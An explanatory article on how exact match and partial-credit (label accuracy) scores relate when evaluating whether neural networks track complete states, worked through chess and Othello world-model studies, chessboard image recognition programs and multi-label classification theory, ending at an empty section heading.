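# Exact match and partial credit as tests of whether a model has learned a complete state

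## What is a structured state, and how is a model scored on one?

A structured state is a full description of a situation at one moment, given as a list of variables with a value for each. It might describe the pieces on a chessboard, the contents of several boxes, or what a caller has asked a booking system for so far. Exact match scoring gives a model's predicted state one point if every variable is right and zero otherwise. Partial credit gives it a fraction of a point for each variable that is right.

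Researchers use exact match and partial credit to test whether a neural network can follow a changing situation, a task they call state tracking. They feed the network a sequence of events and compare the state it predicts with the true one. The same network can get very different results on the two scores. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained networks of several designs to follow chess games. Their smallest Transformer (the design behind most large language models) got 95.8% of the variables right on ordinary human games, but only 26.7% of the complete positions, and just 2 games in 10,000 from start to finish. Whether that network has learned to follow a chess game depends on which of the three numbers one uses as the test, and on what "learned" means.

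### A chess position as 75 labels

The running example is the chess position from that benchmark. Walker and Lyons describe each position with 75 labels. A label is the smallest variable that is scored separately, and each label belongs to a component, which is a named part of the state.

| Component | Variable | Labels | Values per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Squares | 64 | 13 (empty, or one of 12 pieces) |
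| Rules | Side to move | 1 | 2 |
| Rules | Castling rights | 4 | 2 |
| Rules | En passant file | 1 | 9 (none, or a to h) |
| Rules | En passant rank | 1 | 3 (none, 3 or 6) |
| Counters | Halfmove clock | 2 | 256 |
| Counters | Fullmove number | 2 | 256 |

The eleven labels below the first row hold information that the positions of the pieces don't show. Castling is a joint move of king and rook, and a player loses the right to it once the king or that rook has moved. En passant is a pawn capture that is legal for one turn only, so the state must include the square where it is possible. The halfmove clock counts single turns since the last capture or pawn move, which matters for a draw rule, and the fullmove number counts the moves of the game. Each counter is a 16-bit integer spread over two one-byte labels, so move 300 becomes 1 and 44 (1 × 256 + 44). Some labels are much easier to predict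 than others. For example, the upper byte of the halfmove clock is always 0, because the rules end a game long before that clock reaches 256.

This list follows FEN, the standard one-line notation for chess positions. Like FEN, it omits the game's earlier positions, which an arbiter would need to rule on a draw by repetition. A state is therefore "complete" only relative to a chosen list of labels.

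The same scheme fits worlds without a board. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Li, Nye and Andreas described the situation in a short text as a set of propositions, such as "the chest is empty" or "the chest contains the key". Each proposition is one label, marked true, false or unknown.

### The design of Chess-World-Model

The networks in Chess-World-Model read the moves of a game one at a time. They output all 75 labels before the first move and again after every move. Chess software replays the game and supplies the true state, so the correct value of every label is known. The training data are 10 million human games from Lichess, a free chess server.

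Walker and Lyons test each network on three sets of 10,000 games. The first contains human games from the month after the training data. In the second, a program picks uniformly among the legal moves at every turn until the game ends, which soon leads to positions that human players would almost never reach. These random games are also much longer, averaging 328 single turns against 69 for the human games. A network might fail on them because the positions are strange or because the games are long. The third set separates these explanations by cutting the random games to the lengths of the human ones. The random games use the same 1,968 combinations of start square, end square and promotion as the training games, so only the order of the moves and the resulting positions are new.

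The main comparison covers four families of network. The Transformer uses all earlier moves at every step. SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet are recurrent, meaning they keep a running summary of the game and update it with each move. Each family comes in four sizes, from about 3 million to about 43 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and all the networks have the same inputs, outputs and training procedure. All of them are far smaller than commercial language models.

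### Getting a state out of a network

A network computes activations, which are long lists of numbers, on the way from input to output. The 75 labels can't be looked up directly in these numbers, so a readout has to turn the activations into a state. There are three common kinds of readout, and a score means something different with each.

Chess-World-Model uses trained output heads, which are final layers that convert activations into a value for each label. The heads are trained together with the rest of the network, with the true state as the target. A high score therefore shows that a network of this design can learn to compute the state when trained to do so, but not whether it would learn this without that training.

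Researchers usually study that other question with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a finished network's activations to predict one label each. The best-known example uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one enemy disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves, then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

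Their results also show that a probe's error rate can depend heavily on the type of probe. In the version of Othello-GPT that learned from random legal games, linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got 22.2% of squares wrong after the seventh of the network's eight layers. Probes with one extra layer of computation got 1.7% wrong from the same activations. So a failed probe does not prove that the information is missing, and *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) makes the same reservation about its own linear probes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style survey, explains the opposite worry for Othello, that a more powerful probe may have computed the board when the network did not. The survey adds that linear probes do recover the board once the squares are coded as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. This considerably weakens the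 worry, though the result depended on changing the labels.

Probing studies often cover less of the state, too. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) probes chess networks for the same 13 values on the same 64 squares, but not for castling rights, en passant or counters. A perfect score on these probes would mean that the whole board is correct, but the board is only one of the three components in Chess-World-Model.

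The remaining kind of readout is a written answer. In *Grid-Bench* (2026), Xu, Song and colleagues gave six large language models a grid of about 250 cells, the rules for changing it and a list of events, all as text, and asked for the entire final grid. This method doesn't require access to the inside of the model, as probes do. In *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025), Harang and colleagues object to probes for requiring that access, since internal states differ from model to model and are hard to interpret. However, a written answer reveals little about what the activations hold. The models in Grid-Bench could use up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for their reasoning and answer together, so they may have reached a correct grid through long written reasoning. Xu and colleagues say that linking their results to internal representations would take evidence about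 the intermediate computation.

A network that can only output moves can be tested on the state one piece at a time, without an extra classifier. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal et al., 2021) uses a notation that writes each move as a start square and an end square. A tester can give the network a game so far, add a start square, and see which end squares receive a high probability. If they are the squares a bishop could reach from there, the network has in some form kept track of a bishop.

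### The four scores

Whatever the readout, the arithmetic is the same. Take $N$ predicted states with $K$ labels each, and let $c_{n,k}$ be 1 if label $k$ of state $n$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. Label accuracy, the basic partial-credit score, is the average share of labels that are right:

$$\text{label accuracy} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_{n,k}$$

Exact match is the share of states in which every label is right. The formula replaces the inner sum with a product, since a product of ones and zeros is 1 only when it contains no zero:

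$$\text{exact match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\prod_{k=1}^{K} c_{n,k}$$

Component exact match applies the same test to the labels of one component $S$, such as the 64 squares of the board, and ignores the others:

$$\text{component exact match}_S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\prod_{k\in S} c_{n,k}$$

Trajectory exact match is the strictest. It is the share of whole sequences in which the state is exactly right at every step. With $G$ games, and $T_g$ for the set of states in game $g$:

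$$\text{trajectory exact match} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\prod_{n\in T_g}\prod_{k=1}^{K} c_{n,k}$$

Suppose White opens by moving a knight from g1 to f3. If a network returns the resulting position with a white bishop on f3 instead of the knight, and everything else correct, it gets one of the 75 labels wrong.

| Score | Labels right | Result for this position |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 74 of 75 | 98.7% |
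| Component exact match, rules | 7 of 7 | 1 |
| Component exact match, counters | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Component exact match, board | 63 of 64 | 0 |
| Exact match | 74 of 75 | 0 |

If the network gets the knight's position wrong once, trajectory exact match is 0 for the entire game, even if the network gets it right a move later and makes no other mistake. Exact match would also have been 0 if all 75 labels had been wrong. Xu and colleagues write that the score "treats all incorrect states alike", so they also report the number of wrong cells.

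The way scores are averaged can change these figures a good deal. Walker and Lyons pool the positions of all games before they divide, so longer games count for more. If a test has one game of 40 positions, all exactly right, and another of 360 positions, half of them exactly right, pooled exact match is 220 out of 400, or 55%. The average of the two games' rates is 75%, and trajectory exact match is 50%.

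A written answer can also fail to contain a usable state. Grid-Bench counts an invalid answer as zero for exact match but excludes it from cell accuracy, the benchmark's version of label accuracy. After 64 events, Claude 5 Sonnet had a cell accuracy of 90.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 81.6%. But Claude 5 Sonnet had returned a valid grid in only 58 of 192 cases, compared with 191 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If invalid answers counted as zero, the figures would be about 27% and 81%. Partial-credit scores from written answers are therefore hard to interpret without the number of valid answers.

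### What "internalised" can mean

Good scores tempt people to write that a model "has internalised the state", and the phrase covers at least three different claims.

The weakest claim is that the state is decodable, meaning that a readout can recover the labels from the activations with accuracy well above chance. Label accuracy is the natural evidence for this. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, add three conditions that keep the claim from being trivial. The readout must be simple, or it may be computing the state itself. An equally simple readout must not succeed on the raw input, or the network has added nothing. And the state must not be recoverable just as simply from the output the network was trained to produce, since the task would then have almost forced the network to represent it. Chess-World-Model deliberately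 fails the last condition, because its output is the state. It therefore tests which designs can learn to track a state, but it is poorly suited to finding representations that a network develops without being trained to output them.

A stronger claim is that the whole state can be decoded at once, with all 75 labels correct for the same position. Exact match tests this directly. Much of the literature has accepted less than this. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept approximate decoding, let the required accuracy depend on context, and find it reasonable that one earlier study inferred a world model from probes that were well above chance but far from perfect. A reader who takes "the model represents the board" to mean the entire board may read more into such a result than the experiment measured.

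The third claim is that the model uses the decoded state, meaning that its behaviour depends on that state. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes use one of three criteria for saying that a system represents something. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give a simple case in which a state can be decoded but is not used. The activations have two parts, one of which contains the state, while the later layers of the network read only the other. A probe could then score 100% on label accuracy and exact match even though the state has no effect on anything the network does. Testing for use requires another kind of experiment, such as changing the activations and observing the output. Results so far differ. Edits to the decoded board changed Othello-GPT's predicted moves to suit the edited board, but Balogh and Jelasity found no causal role for the decoded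 board in most of their chess networks.

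## How do label accuracy and exact match constrain each other?

Suppose a network predicts 100 chess positions of 75 labels each and gets 99% of the labels right, so it makes 75 mistakes among 7,500 labels. If every mistake falls in a different position, 75 positions contain a mistake and exact match is 25%. If all 75 mistakes fall in the same position, the other 99 are perfect and exact match is 99%. Label accuracy depends only on the number of mistakes, while exact match also depends on how they are spread over the positions.

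### The lowest and highest possible exact match

Write $A$ for label accuracy, $E$ for exact match and $K$ for the number of labels in a state. The average state then has $K(1-A)$ wrong labels, and a share $1-E$ of the states have at least one. A wrong state contains at least 1 wrong label and at most $K$, so the average number of wrong labels per state must lie between $1-E$ and $K(1-E)$:

$$1-E \;\le\; K(1-A) \;\le\; K(1-E)$$

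The left half gives a lower bound on exact match and the right half an upper bound. Since exact match can't be negative, the result is:

$$\max\bigl(0,\;1-K(1-A)\bigr) \;\le\; E \;\le\; A$$

For a given label accuracy, exact match reaches its upper bound when every wrong state has all of its labels wrong. It reaches its lower bound when no state has more than one wrong label or, if there are more wrong labels than states, when every state has at least one wrong label.

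Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Multi-label classification*, state the same bounds for programs that attach several yes-or-no tags to one item, such as the topics of a text. They use losses instead of scores, with Hamming loss equal to $1-A$ and subset loss equal to $1-E$. The subset loss is between one and $K$ times the Hamming loss. The bounds also hold for chess squares with 13 possible values, because they depend only on whether each label is right or wrong.

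Label accuracy is a weak guarantee of exact match when the number of labels $K$ in a state is large. The lower bound on exact match stays at 0 until label accuracy passes $1-1/K$, which is 98.67% for a position of 75 labels and 99.6% for a grid of 250 cells. To guarantee that 90% of 75-label positions are exactly right, label accuracy must be 99.87%.

Exact match constrains label accuracy just as loosely. Solving the same inequality for $A$ gives a label accuracy between $E$ and $1-(1-E)/K$. A network that never gets a complete chess position right may have a label accuracy as low as 0% or as high as 98.67%.

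Knowing each label's accuracy can lower the upper bound on exact match. A state is correct only if all its labels are correct, so exact match can't exceed the accuracy of the least accurate label. The lower bound doesn't change, because it depends only on the total number of mistakes.

### The independence prediction

The bounds are often too far apart to be useful, and a reference point between them helps. The independence prediction is the exact-match rate one would expect if errors on different labels were unrelated. The probabilities of unrelated events multiply, so the prediction is the product of the label accuracies $a_1, \dots, a_K$:

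$$E_{\text{ind}} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} a_k$$

Exact match rises above this prediction when errors cluster in the same states and falls below it when they are spread across more states. If a model gets each of two labels right in 90% of states, it gets both right in 81% of states when the errors are independent, 90% when they always occur together, and 80% when they never do. The number of mistakes is the same in each case, but two mistakes in the same state make only one state wrong.

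When a paper gives only the average label accuracy, $A^K$ can stand in for the product of the label accuracies. The two are equal if all labels are equally accurate. Otherwise the product is smaller, because the geometric mean of unequal numbers is less than their ordinary mean. $A^K$ is therefore an upper bound on the exact match predicted by independence. An exact match above $A^K$ shows that errors cluster, but one below it may mean either that errors are spread out or that a few labels are much less accurate than the rest.

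Walker and Lyons break down their scores on random games by the number of single turns played so far. Between turns 240 and 260, the largest Gated DeltaNet gets 98.60% of the labels right, but it gets every label right in only 13.23% of positions. If all 75 labels were equally accurate and their errors independent, exact match would be about 35% ($0.986^{75}$). The lower measured rate could mean that errors tend to fall in different positions, or that some labels are much less accurate than others. For example, if one label were right in only 20% of positions and the other 74 shared the remaining errors equally, independent errors would give an exact match of about 16%, close to the measured rate. Unequal accuracy is the more likely explanation, since this network's move counters are by far its weakest component on the random games.

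### Wrong labels per wrong state

When a study reports both scores, they also determine how bad its wrong states are on average. The average state has $K(1-A)$ wrong labels, and all of them sit in the share $1-E$ of states that are wrong. Dividing one by the other gives an exact identity:

$$\text{wrong labels per wrong state} = \frac{K(1-A)}{1-E}$$

On human games, the smallest Transformer gets 95.83% of labels and 26.69% of complete positions right. It makes $75 \times 0.0417$, or about 3.1, mistakes per position on average. Because this is more than one, the bounds only limit exact match to between 0 and 95.83%. If errors were independent, about 4% of positions ($A^{75}$) would be completely right. The actual share is over six times that, so the mistakes must cluster in fewer positions. The wrong positions contain $3.1 / 0.733$, or about 4.3, wrong labels each on average.

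Errors on a board should cluster to some extent. For example, a network that misplaces a knight will usually mislabel at least two squares, the one where it puts the knight and the one where the knight actually is.

Larger networks make fewer mistakes, and their wrong positions also contain fewer mistakes each. Walker and Lyons report more decimal places for their validation games, which are human games used to choose between training runs. On these, the three smaller sizes of Transformer have about 4.2, 1.6 and 1.1 wrong labels per wrong position. Independent, equally likely errors at the same label accuracies would give about 3.2, 1.2 and 1.0. The lowest possible value is 1, and any network approaches it as its mistakes become rare, because rare mistakes seldom fall in the same position by chance. A value near 1 is therefore no evidence that a network spreads its errors out across positions.

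Errors can also cluster because a test mixes easy states with hard ones, even if the errors within each state have no common cause. Suppose a network gets every label right in half of its positions, and in the other half each label independently has a 98% chance of being right. Its label accuracy is 99%. If every label had the same independent 99% chance of being right, exact match would be $0.99^{75}$, or 47%. But the network gets all of the easy positions and 22% of the hard ones exactly right, so its exact match is 61%.

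The largest Transformer shows this effect on the random games. In the table, $A^{75}$ is computed from the label accuracy in each row.

| Single turns played | Label accuracy | $A^{75}$ | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 99.85% | 89.4% | 89.75% |
| 160–180 | 99.68% | 78.6% | 79.95% |
| 240–260 | 99.56% | 71.8% | 72.82% |
| 320–340 | 98.69% | 37.2% | 37.61% |
| 400–420 | 96.04% | 4.8% | 0.04% |
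| All positions | 99.33% | 60.4% | 72.93% |

Exact match is 12.5 points above $A^{75}$ over all positions, but never more than 1.5 points above it in the first four rows. Most of the apparent clustering thus seems to come from pooling early positions, where the network rarely errs, with late ones, where it often does. Some clustering must remain within those rows, because the labels are not equally easy and the true independence prediction is therefore lower than $A^{75}$. After 400 turns, exact match drops far below the ceiling, as it did for Gated DeltaNet at an earlier stage.

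A single comparison of $E$ with $A^K$ therefore can't show why errors cluster. Explaining the clustering requires breaking down the errors by position or knowing how the system works.

### Two programs that read a chessboard from an image

The cause is visible in programs that turn a picture of a chessboard into a position. These programs don't follow a game, but their output has the same form as the board component in Chess-World-Model. *Determining Chess Game State From an Image* (Wölflein and Arandjelović, 2021) describes a program called Chesscog. *Chess Position Recognition using Faster R-CNN* (Govind and Arandjelović, 2026) introduces a newer program and compares it with Chesscog. Both studies used the same collection of 4,888 computer-rendered images and tested on 342 of them.

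The newer program gets 0.43% of squares wrong and Chesscog 0.23%. The predicted columns below assume that errors are independent and equally likely on every square.

| Wrong squares on the board | Newer program, predicted | Newer program, measured | Chesscog, predicted | Chesscog, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | 76.6% | 86.3% | 93.9% |
| One | 21.0% | 19.9% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Two or more | 3.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

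The newer program's errors look almost independent in every row, while Chesscog's appear to cluster on fewer boards. Chesscog's lower error rate alone would raise the share of boards with no errors from 75.9% to 86.3%, and clustering adds another 7.6 points.

The clustered errors were all on one board. Of Chesscog's 342 test boards, 321 had no errors, 20 had one wrong square and one had more. The per-square error rate of 0.23% amounts to about 50 wrong squares, so about 30 of them were on that one board.

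Chesscog works in stages, which suggests why so many of its errors fall on one board. It finds the corners of the board, cuts the image into 64 squares, decides which squares are occupied, and then identifies the pieces. If the corners are wrong, the program cuts every square from the wrong place. Wölflein and Arandjelović report a corner accuracy of 99.71%, or one failure in 342 images. Their figures for the later stages, an occupancy error rate of 0.08% and three misidentified pieces, add up to about 20 wrong squares. That matches the 20 boards with one mistake, so the board with about 30 is very likely the one with the wrong corners. Without that board, Chesscog's error rate per square would be about 0.09%. Independent errors at that rate would leave 94.3% of boards without a mistake, and the measured share would be 94.1%, so Chesscog's errors would look independent.

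The average does not show how errors are distributed across wrong boards. By the identity, Chesscog has about 2.4 wrong squares per wrong board, yet 20 of its 21 wrong boards had exactly one. Two studies could therefore report the same label accuracy and exact match but have quite different kinds of failure.

The same pattern appears in the 4,400 training images, which are stronger evidence than one test image. Chesscog got 0.42% of their squares wrong, almost exactly the newer program's error rate on its test images. But Chesscog read 94.8% of the boards perfectly, against 76.6% for the newer program. Fewer than 1% of Chesscog's boards had two or more wrong squares, and those averaged about 26 each. Programs usually do better on images they were trained on, but that doesn't change the finding that exact match differed by 18 points when label accuracy was nearly equal.

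Other image readers can fail in the same way. In one photograph from *CVChess* (2025), a slightly steeper camera angle led to 25 wrong squares on a single board.

The newer program makes a different kind of mistake. It detects the pieces and the board separately in the full image. When Govind and Arandjelović supplied the true outlines and types of the pieces, the program's estimate of the board put every piece on the correct square in all test images. Its errors must therefore come from detecting the pieces. It often mistakes the head of a bishop, king or queen for an extra pawn. Each such error affects only one of the 64 squares.

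Chesscog is given which side of the board is White's, while the newer program has to work this out. A mistake about orientation would turn the whole position around and cause many errors at once. The newer program made this mistake three times on the training images but never on the test images, so orientation does not explain why it read fewer test boards perfectly than Chesscog. The absence of such mistakes in the test may make the program look slightly better than it is, because the researchers refined their method of locating the board partly by looking at its results on test images.

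### What published probe accuracies leave open

Both image papers report label accuracy and exact match, so a reader can work out how the errors cluster. Probe studies of board games usually report only the accuracy per square.

For Othello, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports 98.5% accuracy for probes that classify each square as mine, theirs or empty. Singh, Wen and colleagues report 99.4% on 10,000 test games in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). The best linear probes reach 99.5% in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) and 99.6% in Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). For chess, Karvonen trained two networks to predict the written record of human games one character at a time in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language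 Models* (2024). The best probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly on the 8-layer network and 99.6% on the 16-layer one.

All of these boards have 64 squares, so the bounds apply directly.

| Study | Game | Squares right | Lowest possible share of whole boards | $A^{64}$ | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How High Is 0.6?* | Othello | 98.5% | 4.0% | 38.0% | 98.5% |
| Karvonen, 8 layers | Chess | 99.1% | 42.4% | 56.1% | 99.1% |
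| Singh and colleagues | Othello | 99.4% | 61.6% | 68.0% | 99.4% |
| *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* | Othello | 99.5% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 99.5% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Othello | 99.6% | 74.4% | 77.4% | 99.6% |
| Karvonen, 16 layers | Chess | 99.6% | 74.4% | 77.4% | 99.6% |

The ranges overlap so much that a probe with higher square accuracy can have a lower exact-match score. A probe that gets 98.5% of squares right might recover 98% of boards in full, while one that gets 99.6% right might recover only 75%. The earliest Othello-GPT probes got at least 1.7% of squares wrong, so the lower bound on their exact match is 0.

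Even these ranges are more precise than the data support, because the lower bound multiplies any uncertainty in label accuracy by 64. *How High Is 0.6?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 98.0% to 98.9% for its probes. The lower bound rises from 0 to about 30% across that interval, and $A^{64}$ rises from 27% to 49%. Rounding adds further uncertainty, since a reported 99.6% may stand for anything from 99.55% to 99.65%, which puts the lower bound between about 71% and 78%.

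*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes an earlier result, an error rate of roughly 2% per square, as "correct reconstruction of over 98 percent of the board state". This is right if it means that, on average, 98% of the squares on a board are correct. But a reader could easily take it to mean that 98% of boards are entirely correct, and at that error rate the share of entirely correct boards could be anywhere from 0 to 98%.

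*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from near-perfect accuracy on single squares that a linear readout can recover "the full board state at any stage of the game". But even at 99.6% accuracy per square, as many as a quarter of the boards could contain an error. "At any stage" is also doubtful, since Nanda and colleagues found that their probes become less accurate towards the end of the game.

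This literature seems to contain no published whole-board rates for Othello or chess probes. The closest result is a chart by Nanda and colleagues that shows, for each stage of the game, the earliest layer of Othello-GPT at which the probe gets all 64 squares right. The chart also shows the share of positions in which no layer does, which grows as the game goes on, but the text gives no number for it. Subtracting that share from 100% would give the share of positions that the probe gets entirely right at one or more layers, which is an upper bound on exact match at any single layer.

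The chart suggests that errors cluster in late positions, which would raise the share of fully correct boards above the independence prediction. But the squares are unlikely to be equally easy. In Othello, a disc in a corner can never change colour, while discs near the centre may change many times. If accuracy differs between squares, the independence prediction is itself below $A^{64}$, so the column of powers in the table is not an estimate of the missing rates.

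Anyone who has run all 64 probes on the same test positions can find those rates without a new experiment, by counting the positions where all 64 predictions are correct.

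## Why can the best guess for each label make a bad whole?

Most board probes choose the most likely content of each square separately. This maximizes the average number of correct squares, but when the probe is uncertain, the chosen contents may form a board that is very unlikely or even impossible. Choosing the most likely whole board maximizes the chance of getting every square right, and that board can differ from the one built square by square.

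### The three-lamp example

Suppose a room has three lamps and exactly one is off, with each equally likely to be the one. Each lamp is then on with probability 2/3, so "on" is the best guess for every lamp. Guessing that all three are on always gets two of the three labels right, but never the whole state.

The alternative is to guess one of the possible arrangements, for example that only the first lamp is off. This guess is completely right a third of the time. Otherwise it gets two of the three lamps wrong, the first lamp and the one that is really off. Its label accuracy is therefore 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/3, or 5/9.

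| Guess | Label accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| All three on | 2/3 | 0 |
| Only the first lamp off | 5/9 | 1/3 |

Both guesses rest on the same information about the lamps, so the difference in scores reflects no difference in knowledge.

The general rule comes from research on tagging programs, or multi-label classification. Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012), in *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification*, worked out the best prediction under each score. Let $x$ be the information available, $Y$ the true state with labels $Y_1, \dots, Y_K$, and $\hat{y}$ the guess. The expected scores are:

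$$\text{expected label accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(Y_k = \hat{y}_k \mid x)$$

$$\text{expected exact match} = P(Y = \hat{y} \mid x)$$

Expected label accuracy depends only on how likely each label is to be correct, so guessing the most likely value for each label maximises it. Expected exact match is the probability that the whole guess is correct, so guessing the most likely whole state maximises it. Finding that state can require knowing how the labels depend on each other, which can't be worked out from their separate probabilities.

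A prediction chosen for label accuracy can do very badly on exact match. Suppose there are two lamps, with a 49% chance that only the first is on, a 49% chance that only the second is on, and a 2% chance that both are off. Each lamp has a 51% chance of being off, so the best guess for each label is "off", but both guesses are right together only 2% of the time. Guessing that only the first lamp is on would be right 49% of the time and would lower expected label accuracy only from 51% to 50%. This is a small case of a construction by Dembczyński and colleagues, who proved that the loss in exact match can get arbitrarily close to 50 percentage points but never reach it.

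The most likely whole state can also be a poor choice. Suppose eight lamps have ten possible arrangements: all on, all off, and the eight in which a single lamp is on. If "all on" has a probability just above 10% and the others just below, it is the best guess for exact match, but it gets about 20% of the labels right on average. "All off" gets about 80% of them right and is almost as likely to be exactly correct.

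### Impossible boards from separate classifiers

The chess probes of Karvonen and of Balogh and Jelasity classify each square separately. Suppose such a probe can determine everything about a board from the activations except whether the white king is on f1, g1 or h1, and the three squares are equally likely. Each is then empty with probability 2/3, so the probe labels all three empty and returns a board with no white king, which no chess game can produce.

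The probe gets 63 of 64 squares right, or 98.4%, but never gets the whole board right. A readout that placed the king on one of the three squares would average 97.9% of squares correct and get the whole board right a third of the time. The activations narrow the board to three possibilities, but the separate classifiers return none of them. So an impossible decoded board is only weak evidence that the network's own information is incoherent.

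The best guesses can also include extra kings. If two squares each have a 40% chance of holding the white king, and several other values split the remaining 60% on each, "white king" may be the most likely value for both.

A probe can share parameters between squares and still choose the colour of each square separately. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of Othello-GPT, uses a probe whose squares share most of their parameters, so it needs only 57.6% as many parameters as separate linear classifiers. But its formula still scores each colour for each square, and no term scores a combination of squares.

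The output heads in Chess-World-Model have the same limitation. Walker and Lyons train the 75 heads by adding up one penalty per label, the negative logarithm of the probability that the head gave to the correct value. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the heads can only represent uncertainty that treats the labels as independent. For the three lamps, the best such heads could do is give each lamp a 2/3 chance of being on. Multiplying these chances puts 56% of the probability on impossible arrangements, including 30% on "all on", which is twice as much as any possible arrangement gets.

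### What a joint readout changes

A joint readout chooses the values of several labels together. The most direct kind, called a label powerset, treats every complete state as its own class and picks the most likely one. Dembczyński and colleagues compared it with separate classifiers on four standard datasets. The table shows their results with the more flexible of the two learning methods they tried.

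| Data | Labels per item | Separate, label accuracy | Separate, exact match | Powerset, label accuracy | Powerset, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions of yeast genes | 14 | 80.1% | 15.9% | 78.8% | 24.4% |
| Emotions in songs | 6 | 78.0% | 23.8% | 77.1% | 33.7% |
| Outdoor scenes | 6 | 90.9% | 54.9% | 91.3% | 70.6% |
| Medical notes | 45 | 98.8% | 59.1% | 98.2% | 54.7% |

On the genes and songs, the powerset gained about 9 or 10 points of exact match and lost about 1 point of label accuracy, as the theory would suggest, though a loss that small could be due to chance. It did better on both scores for the scenes and worse on both for the medical notes, which had 45 labels and only 333 training examples. The powerset has the right target for exact match, but that does not help much when there are too few examples to learn the combinations.

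A powerset doesn't work for a chessboard. There are about $10^{71}$ ways to fill 64 squares with 13 values, and a powerset normally includes only the combinations in its training data, so it could never return a new position.

A classifier chain is more practical. It predicts the labels one after another, using earlier predictions as additional inputs. With the three lamps, it might first predict "on" for the first lamp. The other two are then equally likely to be off, so it picks one of them, and the rule determines the last lamp. The result is always a possible arrangement. A language model writes out a state in much the same way, because each token depends on those before it.

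A chain that picks the most likely value at each step can still miss the most likely combination. Suppose two lamps are both off with a probability of 40%, both on with 30%, and only the first on with 30%. The chain picks "on" for the first lamp, which has a 60% chance, and so ends with a state that has a 30% chance instead of the one with 40%. Early mistakes can also affect later labels. In simulations by Dembczyński and colleagues where the labels followed the same underlying rule, this made errors cluster, which slightly improved exact match but not label accuracy.

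Any joint readout risks adding structure that the network lacks. A researcher could make the chess probe choose the most likely board with exactly one white king. Every board it returned would then have one, even if nothing in the network reflected the rule that each side has one king.

A chain can improve predictions even without an explicit rule. *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (Read, 2022) gives an example with two binary inputs and two labels: whether both inputs are on, and whether exactly one is. A single linear classifier can predict "both" but not "exactly one". If it also receives the answer for "both" as an input, it can compute "exactly one" by adding the two inputs and subtracting twice that answer. The inputs already determine both labels, so the first label provides no new information, but using it lets the chain compute more than a single linear classifier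 can.

A chain of linear probes could do the same, which again raises the worry that a powerful probe computes the board itself. A fairer comparison gives separate probes the same computing power. Dembczyński and colleagues found that a powerset classifier solved a similar problem on which separate linear classifiers failed, but separate non-linear classifiers solved it too.

### When one prediction serves both scores

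The best guesses for the individual labels match the most likely complete state if the labels are independent given the available information. For example, if each of three lamps is independently on with probability 2/3, "on" is the best guess for each lamp and "all on" is the most likely arrangement. The two predictions also match if some complete state has a probability above one half, because each label value in that state then has a probability above one half too and is the most likely value for its label.

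A chess position meets both conditions for a perfect predictor, because the moves determine the position completely. Walker and Lyons point out that uncertainty in chess comes mainly from the difficulty of combining the history of moves correctly. The scores can therefore conflict only when a network or probe has lost or failed to work out part of the state, and only for positions where no single state is more likely than not. Training separate heads still has the right target, since their total penalty reaches zero only when they give every correct label a probability of 1.

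Wu and Zhu studied a more practical question, whether training for label accuracy also produces good exact match when data are limited. They compared it with training directly for exact match, using a penalty that depends only on the worst label of each state. For both methods they derived guarantees, meaning upper limits on the expected error that hold with high probability. With $K$ labels and $n$ training examples, the limits on exact-match error have this form:

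| Training target | Error on the training data | Allowance for limited data |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | $K$ × average label penalty | grows with $K/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Exact match | average worst-label penalty | grows with $\sqrt{K/n}$ |

Training for label accuracy uses a penalty that is easier to reduce, but its guarantee weakens faster as labels are added. This suggests that it should work well for exact match when states have few labels and less well when they have many.

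Their experiments on six data sets are consistent with this. Training for label accuracy gave higher exact match on the sets with 5, 6, 6 and 53 labels, for example 62.8% against 51.5% on one of the sets with 6. Training directly for exact match did better on the sets with 101 labels (11.1% against 7.9%) and 159 labels (19.8% against 19.0%). The sets also differed in subject and difficulty, so these results don't establish a number of labels above which direct training is better.

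The guarantees assume independent training examples, but positions from the same game are not independent. They also assume a bounded penalty that changes gradually with the model's output, and a family of models that includes linear classifiers but not the networks in Chess-World-Model. Wu and Zhu note that the limits may exceed 1, in which case only their growth with $K$ is informative.

The result is consistent with the one from 2012. The earlier result concerns the best choice when the probabilities are known, while Wu and Zhu ask what a restricted model can learn from examples. Their direct method may not find the most likely whole state. For the three lamps, with the penalty used in their experiments, the optimum gives every lamp a score of exactly zero, halfway between "on" and "off".

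### Scores between label accuracy and exact match

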